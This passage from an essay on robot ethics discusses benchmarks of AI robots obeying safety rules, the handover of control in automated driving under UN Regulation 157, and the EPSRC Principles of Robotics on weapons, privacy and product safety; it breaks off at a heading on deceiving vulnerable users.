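The next version of the benchmark tested whether models could apply rules about a robot's own body, like AutoRT's limit on lifting. For example, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) told a model that each of its arms could carry 10 kilograms and that it must use both for anything heavier, up to 20. They then showed it a picture and asked it to point to the objects it could safely handle. Models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models, since replaced by newer ones, recognised the type of danger in written scenarios more than 90% of the time. So they could understand a rule and still fail to see that it applied to an object in a picture. Training a model to reason about its physical limits before answering improved the results.

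Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is awkward because a robot often needs a quick answer from a computer it carries on board.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models in which one plans and talks to people while another moves the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, also introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The test thus applies to a trained model two conditions that Briggs and Scheutz wrote in logic, capacity and permissibility. Parada does not list any ability to consider the speaker's role.

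Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model also followed safety instructions and noticed people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It halted a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the ability to detect people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". As in AutoRT, the company uses several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier version, lists reasoning about safety alongside lower-level systems that prevent collisions.

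Researchers outside the company describe similar limits. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-run robots, points out that text-based tests cover little of what happens when a robot carries out an instruction. One action can change the dangers around the robot, and restarting a test after a failure does not show that the robot could have recovered, for example after giving away a hospital's medicines.

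### Who answers for a constitution that fails

Suppose the hospital robot runs on a language model with a constitution, and it opens the drawer for an intruder dressed as a nurse. Who has to explain this depends on what went wrong. If no rule required a badge, the hospital should explain why it approved the constitution. If there was such a rule but the model didn't follow it, the model's supplier has to explain the failure, and so does the company that built the robot and relied on a prompt to keep the drawer secure. Ahn and colleagues had published a warning that prompts give no guarantee, so that company could hardly call the failure unforeseeable. If the camera misread a library card as a badge, the robot's manufacturer has to explain the camera's error.

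A written constitution makes this inquiry easier because investigators can read the rules that were in force. Sermanet and colleagues also had their model output the rule behind each refusal. Matarić described the older kind of safety software as spread over many parts of a robot, so investigators may have no comparable document to read.

Sermanet and colleagues write that "humans have the final say" and should review a constitution carefully before using it. But their highest-scoring constitution runs to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and they concede that this is very long for people to read and analyse. A manager who signs it without reading it is formally accountable but has not exercised any judgement. The version with 17,413 characters scored less than three points lower, and a hospital committee could read it in an afternoon. For a robot that works among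 patients, the shorter version seems the better choice despite its lower score.

The hospital may not be entitled to use the model at all. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation. It also says that it has not tested the models on every make of robot. The warning is useful, and a hospital that ignored it would struggle to justify doing so. But it also leaves the hardest testing to customers, who may know much less about the model than its maker does. The alternative first law would still make the hospital responsible for the decision to deploy, but the hospital can decide well only if the supplier tells it how and how often the model fails.

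## Murphy and Woods's rule on handing over control

Murphy and Woods's alternative third law requires a robot to have enough "situated autonomy" to protect itself, as long as it can also pass control smoothly to another agent, usually a person. The handover is needed because even a robot that responds well to people will meet situations it can't handle. In Ohio State University's announcement, Woods called this law the most complex of the three. As an example, he said a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to, in which case the right person must be able to take over.

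### Reflexes for robots with a remote operator

Murphy and Woods don't formally define situated autonomy, but judging by their examples, it is the authority to act without asking when the robot has better information than the person in charge or can react faster. A robot might have this authority for avoiding stairs but not for choosing a route.

Murphy and Woods were puzzled that many expensive robots were less able to protect themselves than a Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner that detects stairs. With military and bomb-disposal robots, a remote operator typically had to make every safety decision. The operator saw the scene late and through a poor interface, and might be tired or overloaded. Murphy and Woods compared this to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck.

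Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a kerb at 1.5 metres per second. If the video reaches its operator half a second late and the operator needs another second to react, the robot travels more than two metres before even a conscientious operator can press "stop". Murphy (2019) gave a 2007 mine disaster as an example of demands exceeding an operator's capacity. The operator has to interpret the images, carry out the task and work with a team, while lack of sleep, protective clothing and worry about the consequences reduce what they can manage.

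Engineers have had a partial remedy, guarded motion, since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but its onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit, unless the person explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s engineers could build such protections into robots as reflexes. Murphy and Woods thought cost was probably the main reason for their limited use. Reflexes need extra sensors, and customers tend to be overconfident that nothing unusual will happen.

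### When the robot should overrule the person

With guarded motion, the person makes the final decision, but Murphy and Woods did not think this should always be so. Under the alternative second law, a robot responds to people according to their roles, and a role can have limits. For example, software on some aircraft blocks a pilot's commands if they would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, because there may be no time to ask whether the pilot means them.

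*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has a similar provision for cars. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without input from the driver. It allows the car to weaken or ignore any input the driver does give if the car detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

This protects a driver who wakes up and yanks the wheel, but it works only if the software has assessed the situation correctly. A faulty sensor could lead the software to block the one action that would help, and the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco showed how badly a car can misclassify a collision. Designers therefore have to decide in advance, for each type of situation, whether the machine or the person is likely to have better information. Murphy and Woods treat this as a duty, writing that designers who disregard the research on failed handovers violate an ethical obligation.

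They also point out the irony that more autonomy requires more sophisticated coordination with people. A robot that a person steers every second has no control to hand over, but one that works alone for an hour has to report what it was doing, what has gone wrong and how much time is left.

### The steps of a handover

Consider a car that drives itself on motorways and lets the driver watch a film, but expects the driver to take over on request. Engineers call this conditional automation, or level 3. A handover has these steps:

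1. The car detects that it is reaching its limit, for example because roadworks have removed the lane markings.
2. It warns the driver with a light and a sound or vibration.
3. The driver stops watching the film and regains awareness of the situation, which means seeing what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.
4. The driver takes control. Researchers often date this from the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees.
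5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car runs a fallback, usually slowing to a stop.

The takeover time runs from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input. The time budget runs from the warning to the moment the car would reach its limit.

At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a car travels 100 metres during a four-second takeover. If the car gave its warning 150 metres before the roadworks, the driver has 50 metres left and must brake at more than 6 metres per second squared to stop in time. The UN regulation classes braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre when the car does it. So a driver can take over within the time budget and still need to brake at an emergency level.

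Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore propose setting the budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They calculated that the budgets recommended in earlier experiments implied an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 216 metres in that combined time, so it must recognise the problem from at least that far away.

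Liang and colleagues found that warning drivers much earlier than they need also makes results worse, partly because drivers may take an early warning for a false alarm.

### How people perform when they take over

Murphy and Woods drew on decades of research in aviation. Woods and Nadine Sarter had studied "automation surprises", in which a cockpit's automatic systems do something the crew did not expect, perhaps because the system changed mode unnoticed. A handover can also be "bumpy". An autopilot may compensate for a growing problem, such as ice on the wings, until it reaches its limit and gives the crew an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

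Pilots in this position are "out of the loop", meaning they have been supervising the machine rather than flying and have lost track of what is going on. The U.S. Air Force lists this loss of awareness among the main difficulties with automation, along with the extra mental work of handling a more complex system.

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

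Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials make them look better prepared than they would be on an ordinary commute. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a light alone, though only a few studies compared them. Age had no consistent effect.

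The 2.72-second average is a poor guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The averages also left out participants who never responded, and almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget on this evidence.

Speed doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. In the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers put 97 people in driving simulators for eight trials each. In each trial, participants watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. After two to four minutes, the car signalled them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

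Some participants needed more than 10 seconds to take over, and even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. Phone users often took over quickly but kept playing or watching while they drove. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. They mostly looked at the road ahead and the speedometer, which is not enough for someone about to change lanes.

The researchers had told participants to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", without mentioning a time limit, so the slow responses may partly reflect caution. At one of the two sites, participants had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control. The experiment also provides little evidence about drivers who have watched films for an hour, who would probably do worse.

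One possible improvement is to hand over control gradually. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a system that researchers at Delft University of Technology tried in a simulator. When the driver takes hold of the wheel, the automation stays on but steers with less force, so the two share control for a while. This should reduce the swerving that can follow a takeover, but it can't help a driver who hasn't noticed the roadworks.

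### The UN rule for lane-keeping systems

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record. It originally limited lane-keeping systems to 60 kilometres per hour, but has allowed up to 130 since January 2023. A UN working party was still discussing amendments in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Under the regulation, when the car must warn the driver depends on whether the event is expected. Before an expected event, such as a motorway exit, the car must warn early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected problem, such as a load falling off a truck, it must warn as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must include a light and either a sound or a vibration, and must become more insistent within four seconds. Any film on the car's own screen must stop as soon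 as the warning starts.

The car keeps driving in the meantime and must wait at least 10 seconds after the warning begins before it starts its fallback. Then it slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, switches on its hazard lights and stops. A car that holds a speed of 25 metres per second during the warning covers 250 metres in those 10 seconds and another 78 while braking at that limit.

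This rule doesn't guarantee drivers 10 seconds' notice of every danger, although people often describe it as giving them 10 seconds to take over. When a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, because a driver reading a magazine couldn't take over in time. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the fallback may begin immediately.

The car must also monitor the driver. It must detect at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If the driver responds to a warning just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after it confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. This is a sensible precaution against inattention like that of the phone users in the British experiment, though a driver can look at a road sign without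 taking it in.

The Department for Transport concluded that the variation between drivers raises concerns about whether 10 seconds is adequate. The concern is fair, but a driver who responds late will not necessarily crash, because the car starts stopping and the driver can still take over while it does. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* calls this stop the final option, because a car that stops in its lane is a risk to vehicles behind. Britain has not set a single period in its legislation. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Bill Committee* (2024), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, explains that the right minimum depends on how the vehicle is used.

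The UN's vehicle forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026, but the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and has given countries six months to object.

By contrast, driver-assistance systems, which the United Nations treats as partial automation (level 2), require the driver to stay alert the whole time. The driver may therefore have to take the first step of the handover, noticing that the car has reached its limit. A research review commissioned by the Department for Transport (2026) covers problems that make this arrangement unreliable, including over-reliance, reduced attention and drivers' limited awareness of their responsibilities.

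### Robin Murphy's law

Woods named a rule of thumb "Robin Murphy's law" after his co-author, whose case studies showed how robots underperformed in the field. The name is a pun on Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. The rule is that a robot in real use will fall short of the autonomy its makers intended, and that this will create or worsen a shortage of ways for the robot to coordinate with the people who need the job done.

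The usual source for the law is *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* by Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004). They argue that developers underestimate how much their machines will need to coordinate with people, and that machines are much worse at coordinating than people are.

The second half of the law follows from how organisations plan. Imagine that a delivery company expects each robot to need two minutes of human help every two hours. Forty robots would then need 40 minutes of help an hour, which one operator can provide. If each robot turns out to need help three times an hour, the total rises to 240 minutes, enough to occupy four operators without a break. But the company has hired only one operator, and has probably bought screens and written procedures for only one.

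This law is loose because it generalises from field experience, doesn't quantify the shortfall, and might not hold for a company that sets a modest target. Robotaxis now carry passengers without a human driver, which would have been an ambitious target in 2004, but their operators still employ remote staff. The law is most useful as advice to plan for more human help than the designers expect.

### What makers can expect of human backup

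Nobody can guarantee a smooth handover, because either the machine or the person can fail without warning. The machine may not recognise that it has reached its limit and so never ask for help, or the person may be asleep, ill or too slow. Zhang and colleagues mention takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, meaning the slowest one in 100,000. A fleet of cars that makes a million requests a month would have ten handovers that slow every month.

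A maker can, however, make sure that a failed handover is survivable. The fallback has to be reasonably safe with no help from anyone, and the maker should test it assuming the driver does nothing. In tests with people, the maker should report the slowest responses as well as the average. If the sensors can't see far enough ahead to allow for a slow driver, the car should go more slowly or stay off that road. These precautions cost money and make the product less impressive, which is presumably why a maker might prefer to count on an alert human.

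According to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025), Waymo and others skipped level 3 because handing back control is so complicated. Their cars don't ask passengers to take over, but a handover may still involve a remote assistant, and the Cruise car did not wait for its assistant's reply.

In his talk *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) listed "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the effects of autonomy. The lone operator of the forty delivery robots faces such a gap. The company's safety plan may name the operator as the backup for every robot, but the operator can't watch them all or stop one in time, and may still get the blame after a crash, as the safety driver did when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Under the alternative third law, the company should have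 found out before deployment whether one person could do the job.

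## The EPSRC Principles on weapons, law and product safety

Murphy and Woods worded two of their three laws as requirements on the robot, which left room for dispute over whom those laws bind. Every rule in the EPSRC Principles, drafted a year later, was meant to bind people. The Principles also cover subjects that Murphy and Woods mostly left out, such as weapons, privacy and deception.

### How the group wrote the Principles

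Fourteen people signed the Principles. Nine worked in robotics or computing, and the others included a lawyer, a philosopher and scholars of media and performance. The retreat lasted two and a half days, and neither research council had asked for a set of rules. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted the media to pay more attention to how safe robotics was. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the last day writing.

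The EPSRC Principles deserve some suspicion because they began as reassurance. But Bryson says the academics themselves brought up the two ideas most likely to annoy their colleagues: that robots are not responsible parties under the law, and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do.

The earliest published draft is *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (Edwards, 2010), a blog post of 1 October 2010 by Lilian Edwards, the lawyer in the group. It gives three laws, scribbled on the back of an envelope, that are close to the eventual Principles 1 to 3. Edwards credits the roboticist Alan Winfield with the idea that the laws should be for roboticists instead of robots. A small group that included Winfield and Bryson then worked on the list, which gained two more rules.

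The group wrote each principle in semi-legal language and again in plainer words for the public, and added a commentary. In close paraphrase, the semi-legal versions are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure humans, unless national security requires it.
2. Responsibility lies with humans and not with robots. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy.
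3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and it should be plain that they are machines.
5. Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

The plain versions of the principles are not always equivalent to the semi-legal ones. The plain version of Principle 1 is that nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security. A farm robot that shoots rats complies with the semi-legal version, which protects only humans, but arguably violates the plain one. The plain version of Principle 2 omits the statement that humans are responsible and the words "as far as is practicable".

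Seven broader messages accompany the Principles. The group wanted to encourage responsible research because robots could do a great deal of good. This message began as a "0th" rule, like Asimov's Zeroth Law. The group also warned that bad practice by a few hurts the whole field, and asked roboticists to address public concerns, commit to the best standards, work with experts in law, the arts and social science, and correct journalists' mistakes. Most of the messages concern the reputation of robotics, but in one the group asked whether some things should stay secret, because freely available software could let inexperienced hackers take control of machines that move.

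In *Revisiting Asimov*, Winfield (2011) calls the wording a negotiated compromise and admits he is not entirely happy with it. By then the group had circulated the draft among British roboticists and presented it at a European robotics meeting in Sweden.

### Principle 1 and robots as weapons

Bryson explains each of Principles 1 to 3 as a correction of one of Asimov's laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure anyone. Bryson objects that a robot is not a responsible party, so the rule should stop people from making robots into tools for killing.

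The correction also narrows the rule, because the First Law covers accidents, while Principle 1 covers only robots designed as weapons. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian doesn't breach Principle 1. That case falls under Principle 3, on safety. The Principles also drop Asimov's clause about harm through inaction, so none of the five requires a robot to rescue anyone.

The commentary compares robots with knives, which can spread butter or stab people, and with the guns farmers use on vermin. Almost any robot could hurt somebody if its user were creative enough, so the group based the rule on the designer's main purpose. Edwards's draft had referred only to robots designed "to kill", and a reader of the blog pointed out that this would rule out automated abattoirs. The published version added "humans", so it allows abattoirs but still rules out machines for executions or assisted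 suicide, which the same reader had mentioned.

The national-security exception was the most disputed part. According to Bryson, most of those present had pacifist leanings and would have preferred a rule without it. But armies already had robot weapons, and the group decided that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would make the whole document less influential. A reader of Winfield's blog objected that "national security" can mean anything, depending on one's political views. Winfield admitted that he was least happy with this phrase, but hoped the exception would let roboticists who did military work accept the other rules rather than reject all five.

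The reader had a point, because armies are the main buyers of robots that kill, so the exception takes most such robots out of the rule. The rule still bans lethal robots in civilian life, and Bryson and Winfield both considered that ban worth having. In *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2017) argues against Principle 1, including its exception, on legal and ethical grounds among others.

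The philosopher Vincent Müller doubts that the rule adds anything. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), he points out that European law already reserves weapons of war for the state and licenses some small firearms to private owners. If designing a weapon is legal and arguably ethical, he thinks a special argument is needed to show that designing a robotic one would be wrong.

### Police robots

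Principle 1 might restrict police use of robots more than the law does. In a note added in 2023, Bryson explained that the group meant to allow lethal robots in war but not in policing. The commentary supports this reading because it calls killing people with such tools clearly wrong "outside warfare".

Bryson's reason is that police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. But police may also use lethal force to protect other people, and a robot could be protecting a hostage. A better argument is that using a robot takes the officer out of danger, which removes one of the most common justifications for shooting.

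In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives that a bomb-disposal robot had carried to him. The robot's makers had not designed it to kill, so they had complied with Principle 1, which regulates design but not improvised use by police. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests.

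Müller thinks that barring police from using robotic weapons would go beyond both current law and generally accepted ethics. The San Francisco vote suggests that the ethics, at least, are not settled. Principles may also reasonably require more than the law does, as Müller recommends in the same article.

### The 2022 pledge and armed robots since

In October 2022, six robotics organisations promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes a year of discussion among them. They were responding to individuals who had been publicising home-made attempts to mount weapons on robots anyone could buy, and they worried about losing the public's trust.

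The full letter appears in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The companies promised not to arm their own robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. These promises cover cases that Principle 1 does not. A robot dog built to inspect pipelines complies with Principle 1 whoever buys it, but under the pledge its maker should turn away a buyer who plans to mount a rifle on it.

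The letter also says that the companies do not object to technologies that governments already use for defence and law enforcement. This position resembles the national-security exception, extended to police, but the companies' promise about their own robots makes no exception for armies.

Unitree's record since then shows how hard the promise is to keep. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, reported that Chinese robot dogs with rifles had alarmed American lawmakers. Two years later, an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, which has wheels on its four legs, appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia a few weeks before the robot was unveiled, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*. El Español's *La china Unitree aprovecha un proyecto militar de EEUU* (2026) reported that China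 planned to add Unitree-designed robot dogs to its army.

If the army fitted the weapons itself, Unitree may have kept its pledge not to arm its robots. It should still explain how carefully it reviewed the army's plans, but nobody can make it do so, because the pledge has no inspector and no penalty. Principle 1 would permit the armed robot in any case, because the army could claim the national-security exception.

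The technology has moved between civilian and military use. Martina (2026) reported in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations the American military had helped to fund. The term "multi-use tools" in Principle 1 describes such technology well, but it also makes a rule about the designer's main purpose easy to satisfy.

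Ukraine is another example. Its ground robots have mostly carried supplies to infantry and evacuated people, according to Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. By August 2026, Ukraine was trying to field more armed ones to relieve its outnumbered soldiers, with limited results. Once an army mounts a gun on a supply robot, the purpose it was designed for makes little difference to the people it is used against.

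A treaty could bind armies where Principle 1 does not, but countries have not agreed on one. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, though not for a blanket ban. In November, talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that any country can block a deal because the talks work by consensus, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States. The talks cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human control, whereas Principle 1 makes no distinction between those and a gun robot that a soldier steers.

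### Principle 2 and the care robot that records all day

Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey people. Bryson objects that obeying implies a moral agent. Principle 2 instead treats a robot as ordinary technology and requires the people who design and operate it to obey the law. If an owner sends a delivery robot through a neighbour's garden, neither the owner nor the manufacturer can use the robot's obedience as a defence. But Principle 2 gives no guidance on whose orders a robot should accept, which Murphy and Woods address in their rule about roles.

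According to the commentary, hardly anyone deliberately builds a robot that breaks the law. An engineer with no legal training is more likely to make a robot do its job as well as possible without noticing that this infringes somebody's rights.

Its example is a robot that looks after a vulnerable person at home. The robot would do this best by collecting information about the person day and night and sending it to a hospital. But the person also has a right to privacy and to run their own life, including refusing treatment. The commentary suggests keeping the data only for a limited time, and recommends that designers plan for such rights from the start, for example by providing an off-switch.

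An off-switch makes the conflict visible but does not settle it. Suppose a man with early dementia switches the robot off because he dislikes being watched, and falls an hour later. If the robot had ignored the switch, it might have called an ambulance, but it would have overruled him in his own home. The designer has to choose what the switch does, and the family or the care provider has to decide whether he is still able to make the decision to turn the robot off. Principle 2 lists the interests they should weigh but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

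Bryson adds that a household robot may see documents, hear conversations and learn the family's routine. People who treat it like a pet may forget that it can send this information to a company's server, where hackers could access it.

Müller objected to the words "as far as is practicable", because it is not normally a defence in court to say that you obeyed the law as far as was practicable. If the phrase excuses lawbreaking, he is clearly right. It makes more sense if it qualifies the broader rights, which a care robot may have to balance against each other. British health and safety law uses a similar phrase, but there it defines the extent of the duty. The group could have avoided the problem by applying the words only to the rights.

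Principle 2 also divides the work among designers, users and owners. Designers have to think ahead when a robot can learn. Users may make robots do things no designer foresaw, and an owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. According to the commentary, if the robot still breaks the law, one or more humans are always legally and morally responsible. Edwards had already raised a difficulty with this in 2010, asking whether a manufacturer is negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what its robot would do after a few months of learning. Paula Boddington, in her commentary on the Principles, summarised by the University of Oxford, likewise asks how replacing human agency with robots affects who is responsible.

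### Principle 3, product safety and self-defence

Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect itself. As Bryson puts it, "robots have no selves", so Principle 3 instead protects people from badly made robots. A robot's manufacturer should be exactly as responsible for its working properly as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool. Bryson wanted the wording to stop companies from escaping liability by claiming that robots are unlike anything else.

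The commentary uses existing consumer protections as a model, including safety marks on appliances, British and international standards, and software testing methods. It recommends that the industry soon adopt or develop similar rules, including tests of how well a robot resists hackers, and apply them before any robot goes on sale.

Robot makers still fall short on security. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) reported an investigation by Benn Jordan, who found that the Wi-Fi password was enough to run arbitrary commands on a Unitree robot dog. Besides stealing files, as they could from a laptop, a stranger who takes over a walking robot may be able to steer it into someone. The duty in Principle 3 is right, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to test for such flaws.

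The word "products" causes a smaller problem. Müller notes that some robots are not legally products because nobody sells them. A university's prototype may therefore fall outside product law, though Murphy and Woods's alternative first law would cover it.

Edwards's draft of this rule ended with a bracketed clause allowing robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", which the group removed. According to the commentary, owners may want to protect their robots from thieves and vandals, as they protect houses with alarms, but nobody should arm a robot to defend itself, for example with a built-in taser. The commentary acknowledges that this goes beyond existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

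A delivery robot might be designed to respond with a siren or an electric shock when a thief grabs the groceries. The siren is acceptable, but the shock is not, because it puts groceries ahead of a person's safety. Asimov's ranking gives the same answer. However, the five rules only remove the permission for self-defence and don't prohibit it. A grocery robot with a taser is not "solely or primarily" a weapon, so it doesn't breach Principle 1, and Principle 3 doesn't mention self-defence. The ban appears only in the commentary, so a designer who reads just the five rules will miss it.

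Murphy and Woods require robots to protect themselves, but a robot can do this without being armed, because reflexes such as stopping at a staircase hurt nobody.

### Whether robots are just tools

In April 2016 the AISB, a British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield to reconsider the Principles. The journal *Connection Science* published the contributions in 2017. The sharpest disagreement was over the claim that robots are tools.

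Tony Prescott, who chaired the workshop, noticed that the claim grows as the document goes on. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, points out that Principle 1 calls robots "multi-use tools", which is easy to accept, but the commentary on Principle 2 calls them "just tools". The stronger claim rules out a robot that is also something else, such as a companion. Prescott accepts that most robots were little more than tools at the time, but sees no reason to assume that they must remain so. (Prescott was also a director of a company developing companion robots.)

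Prescott separates what robots are from how people see them, and combines the two questions in a table, simplified here:

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having minds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | Makers and users are responsible, and the danger is deceptive design. | People may value their relationships with robots, or think that robots suffer when they don't. |
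| **Robots have some significant mental capacities** | People may mistreat something that can suffer, without realising it. | People have to live alongside a new kind of being. |

According to Prescott, the EPSRC Principles deal only with the top left box. Prescott also thinks it naive to assume that people will see a robot as a tool once it is obviously a machine. In a 1944 experiment, people watching simple shapes move about a screen described them as living beings with motives, even though they could see that they were shapes.

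Michael Szollosy, who edited the journal issue with Prescott, went further in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), arguing that the Principles failed to last because the people who wrote them had an inadequate understanding of what it means to be human. In the subtitle, he asked whether they were defending an obsolete humanism, roughly the belief that humans are a separate and privileged kind of being.

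Bryson defends the wording as a way to protect people from companies and governments. Robots are charismatic, Bryson argues, and many people are eager to identify with them. This confusion could let an organisation present a robot as responsible for what the organisation did, or even as a substitute for human lives or values. Bryson also argues that nobody should build a robot that is a person, because a manufactured robot has an owner and owning a person is wrong. Bryson does not claim that person-like robots are impossible. On this account, the Principles "do not seek to determine what is possible".

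Part of this dispute is about facts, including how people see robots and whether a machine can be intelligent, feel emotions or suffer. Experiments can test how people see robots. The commentary on Principle 4 treats a robot's intelligence as only an impression of the real thing. Prescott's doubts about this have held up well, since AI systems now solve problems that plainly take intelligence. Whether any robot could suffer is much less clear.

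Who should be responsible for a robot is a policy question that facts about robot minds don't settle. A dog has feelings and makes choices, but its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. Similarly, the law could hold a company responsible for a robot that had some sort of mind. Bryson's main aim therefore doesn't depend on the claim that robots are just tools. Saying instead that the law should treat robots as products would have served that aim without inviting Prescott's objection.

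Whether anyone should build a person-like robot is also a policy question, although the answer depends partly on what such a robot would be like. Even if Bryson is right that owning one would be wrong, a critic could reply that the law might free it instead. Szollosy's charge is strongest in these cases. It matters less in an ordinary collision, where the pedestrian needs somebody to pay for a broken wrist regardless of what it means to be human.

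Müller mainly objects to how the Principles are drafted. Most of them state a supposed fact and then a rule, and he finds the two only loosely connected in Principles 1 and 2. He also complains that the Principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands. A designer might read Principle 3 and wonder whether to follow it, even though manufacturers already face penalties under product law. Müller wants the Principles to state what the law requires and of whom, whether the law should change, and which of their demands go beyond it.

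Edwards had answered a similar complaint in 2010, when a reader wrote that existing law could already handle everything in the draft. Edwards agreed that the three laws added nothing to existing law, though the two later ones added a little. The laws were meant as a blueprint for designers and users, and above all to reassure the public. That explains the mixture, but a blueprint would be more useful if it showed which parts are compulsory.

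### Uptake

Participants at the Sheffield workshop voted on fourteen amendments, additions and reflections, and six won at least 67% support. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the participants also agreed unanimously that the Principles should change through a thorough and inclusive process. But the journal printed the Principles essentially unchanged. Bryson had argued that policy documents should be hard to alter, and that a replacement should take at least as much investment as the original.

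Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited the EPSRC Principles in their 2015 research agenda for robust and beneficial AI, which Boden and colleagues call influential. The citation shows that the Principles reached AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they changed how anyone designed a robot.

Bryson also claims that the AI principles published in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are essentially the same five in a slightly different order. The OECD replaced the rule on weapons with one about human wellbeing. Given that change, and because Bryson helped write the British list, the two lists are probably better described as related than as essentially the same.

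British Standard BS 8611 has the most practical use. It lists ethical risks and gives guidance on reducing them, in the way engineers already assess physical dangers. The risks include deception, intended or not, and anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as if it were human. A draft European code of conduct proposed that researchers include a risk assessment when they apply for funding, and Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* recommends the standard for this purpose. The standard first appeared in April 2016, and the British Standards Institution published a revised edition in 2023. The law doesn't require companies to follow it, but a hospital can refuse to buy care robots from a manufacturer that hasn't.

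## The EPSRC rule against deceiving vulnerable users

A robot can pass every safety test that Principle 3 calls for and still lead a lonely owner to believe it loves them. Under Principle 4, designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and should make it plain that a robot is a machine.

### Apparent emotion and its exploitation

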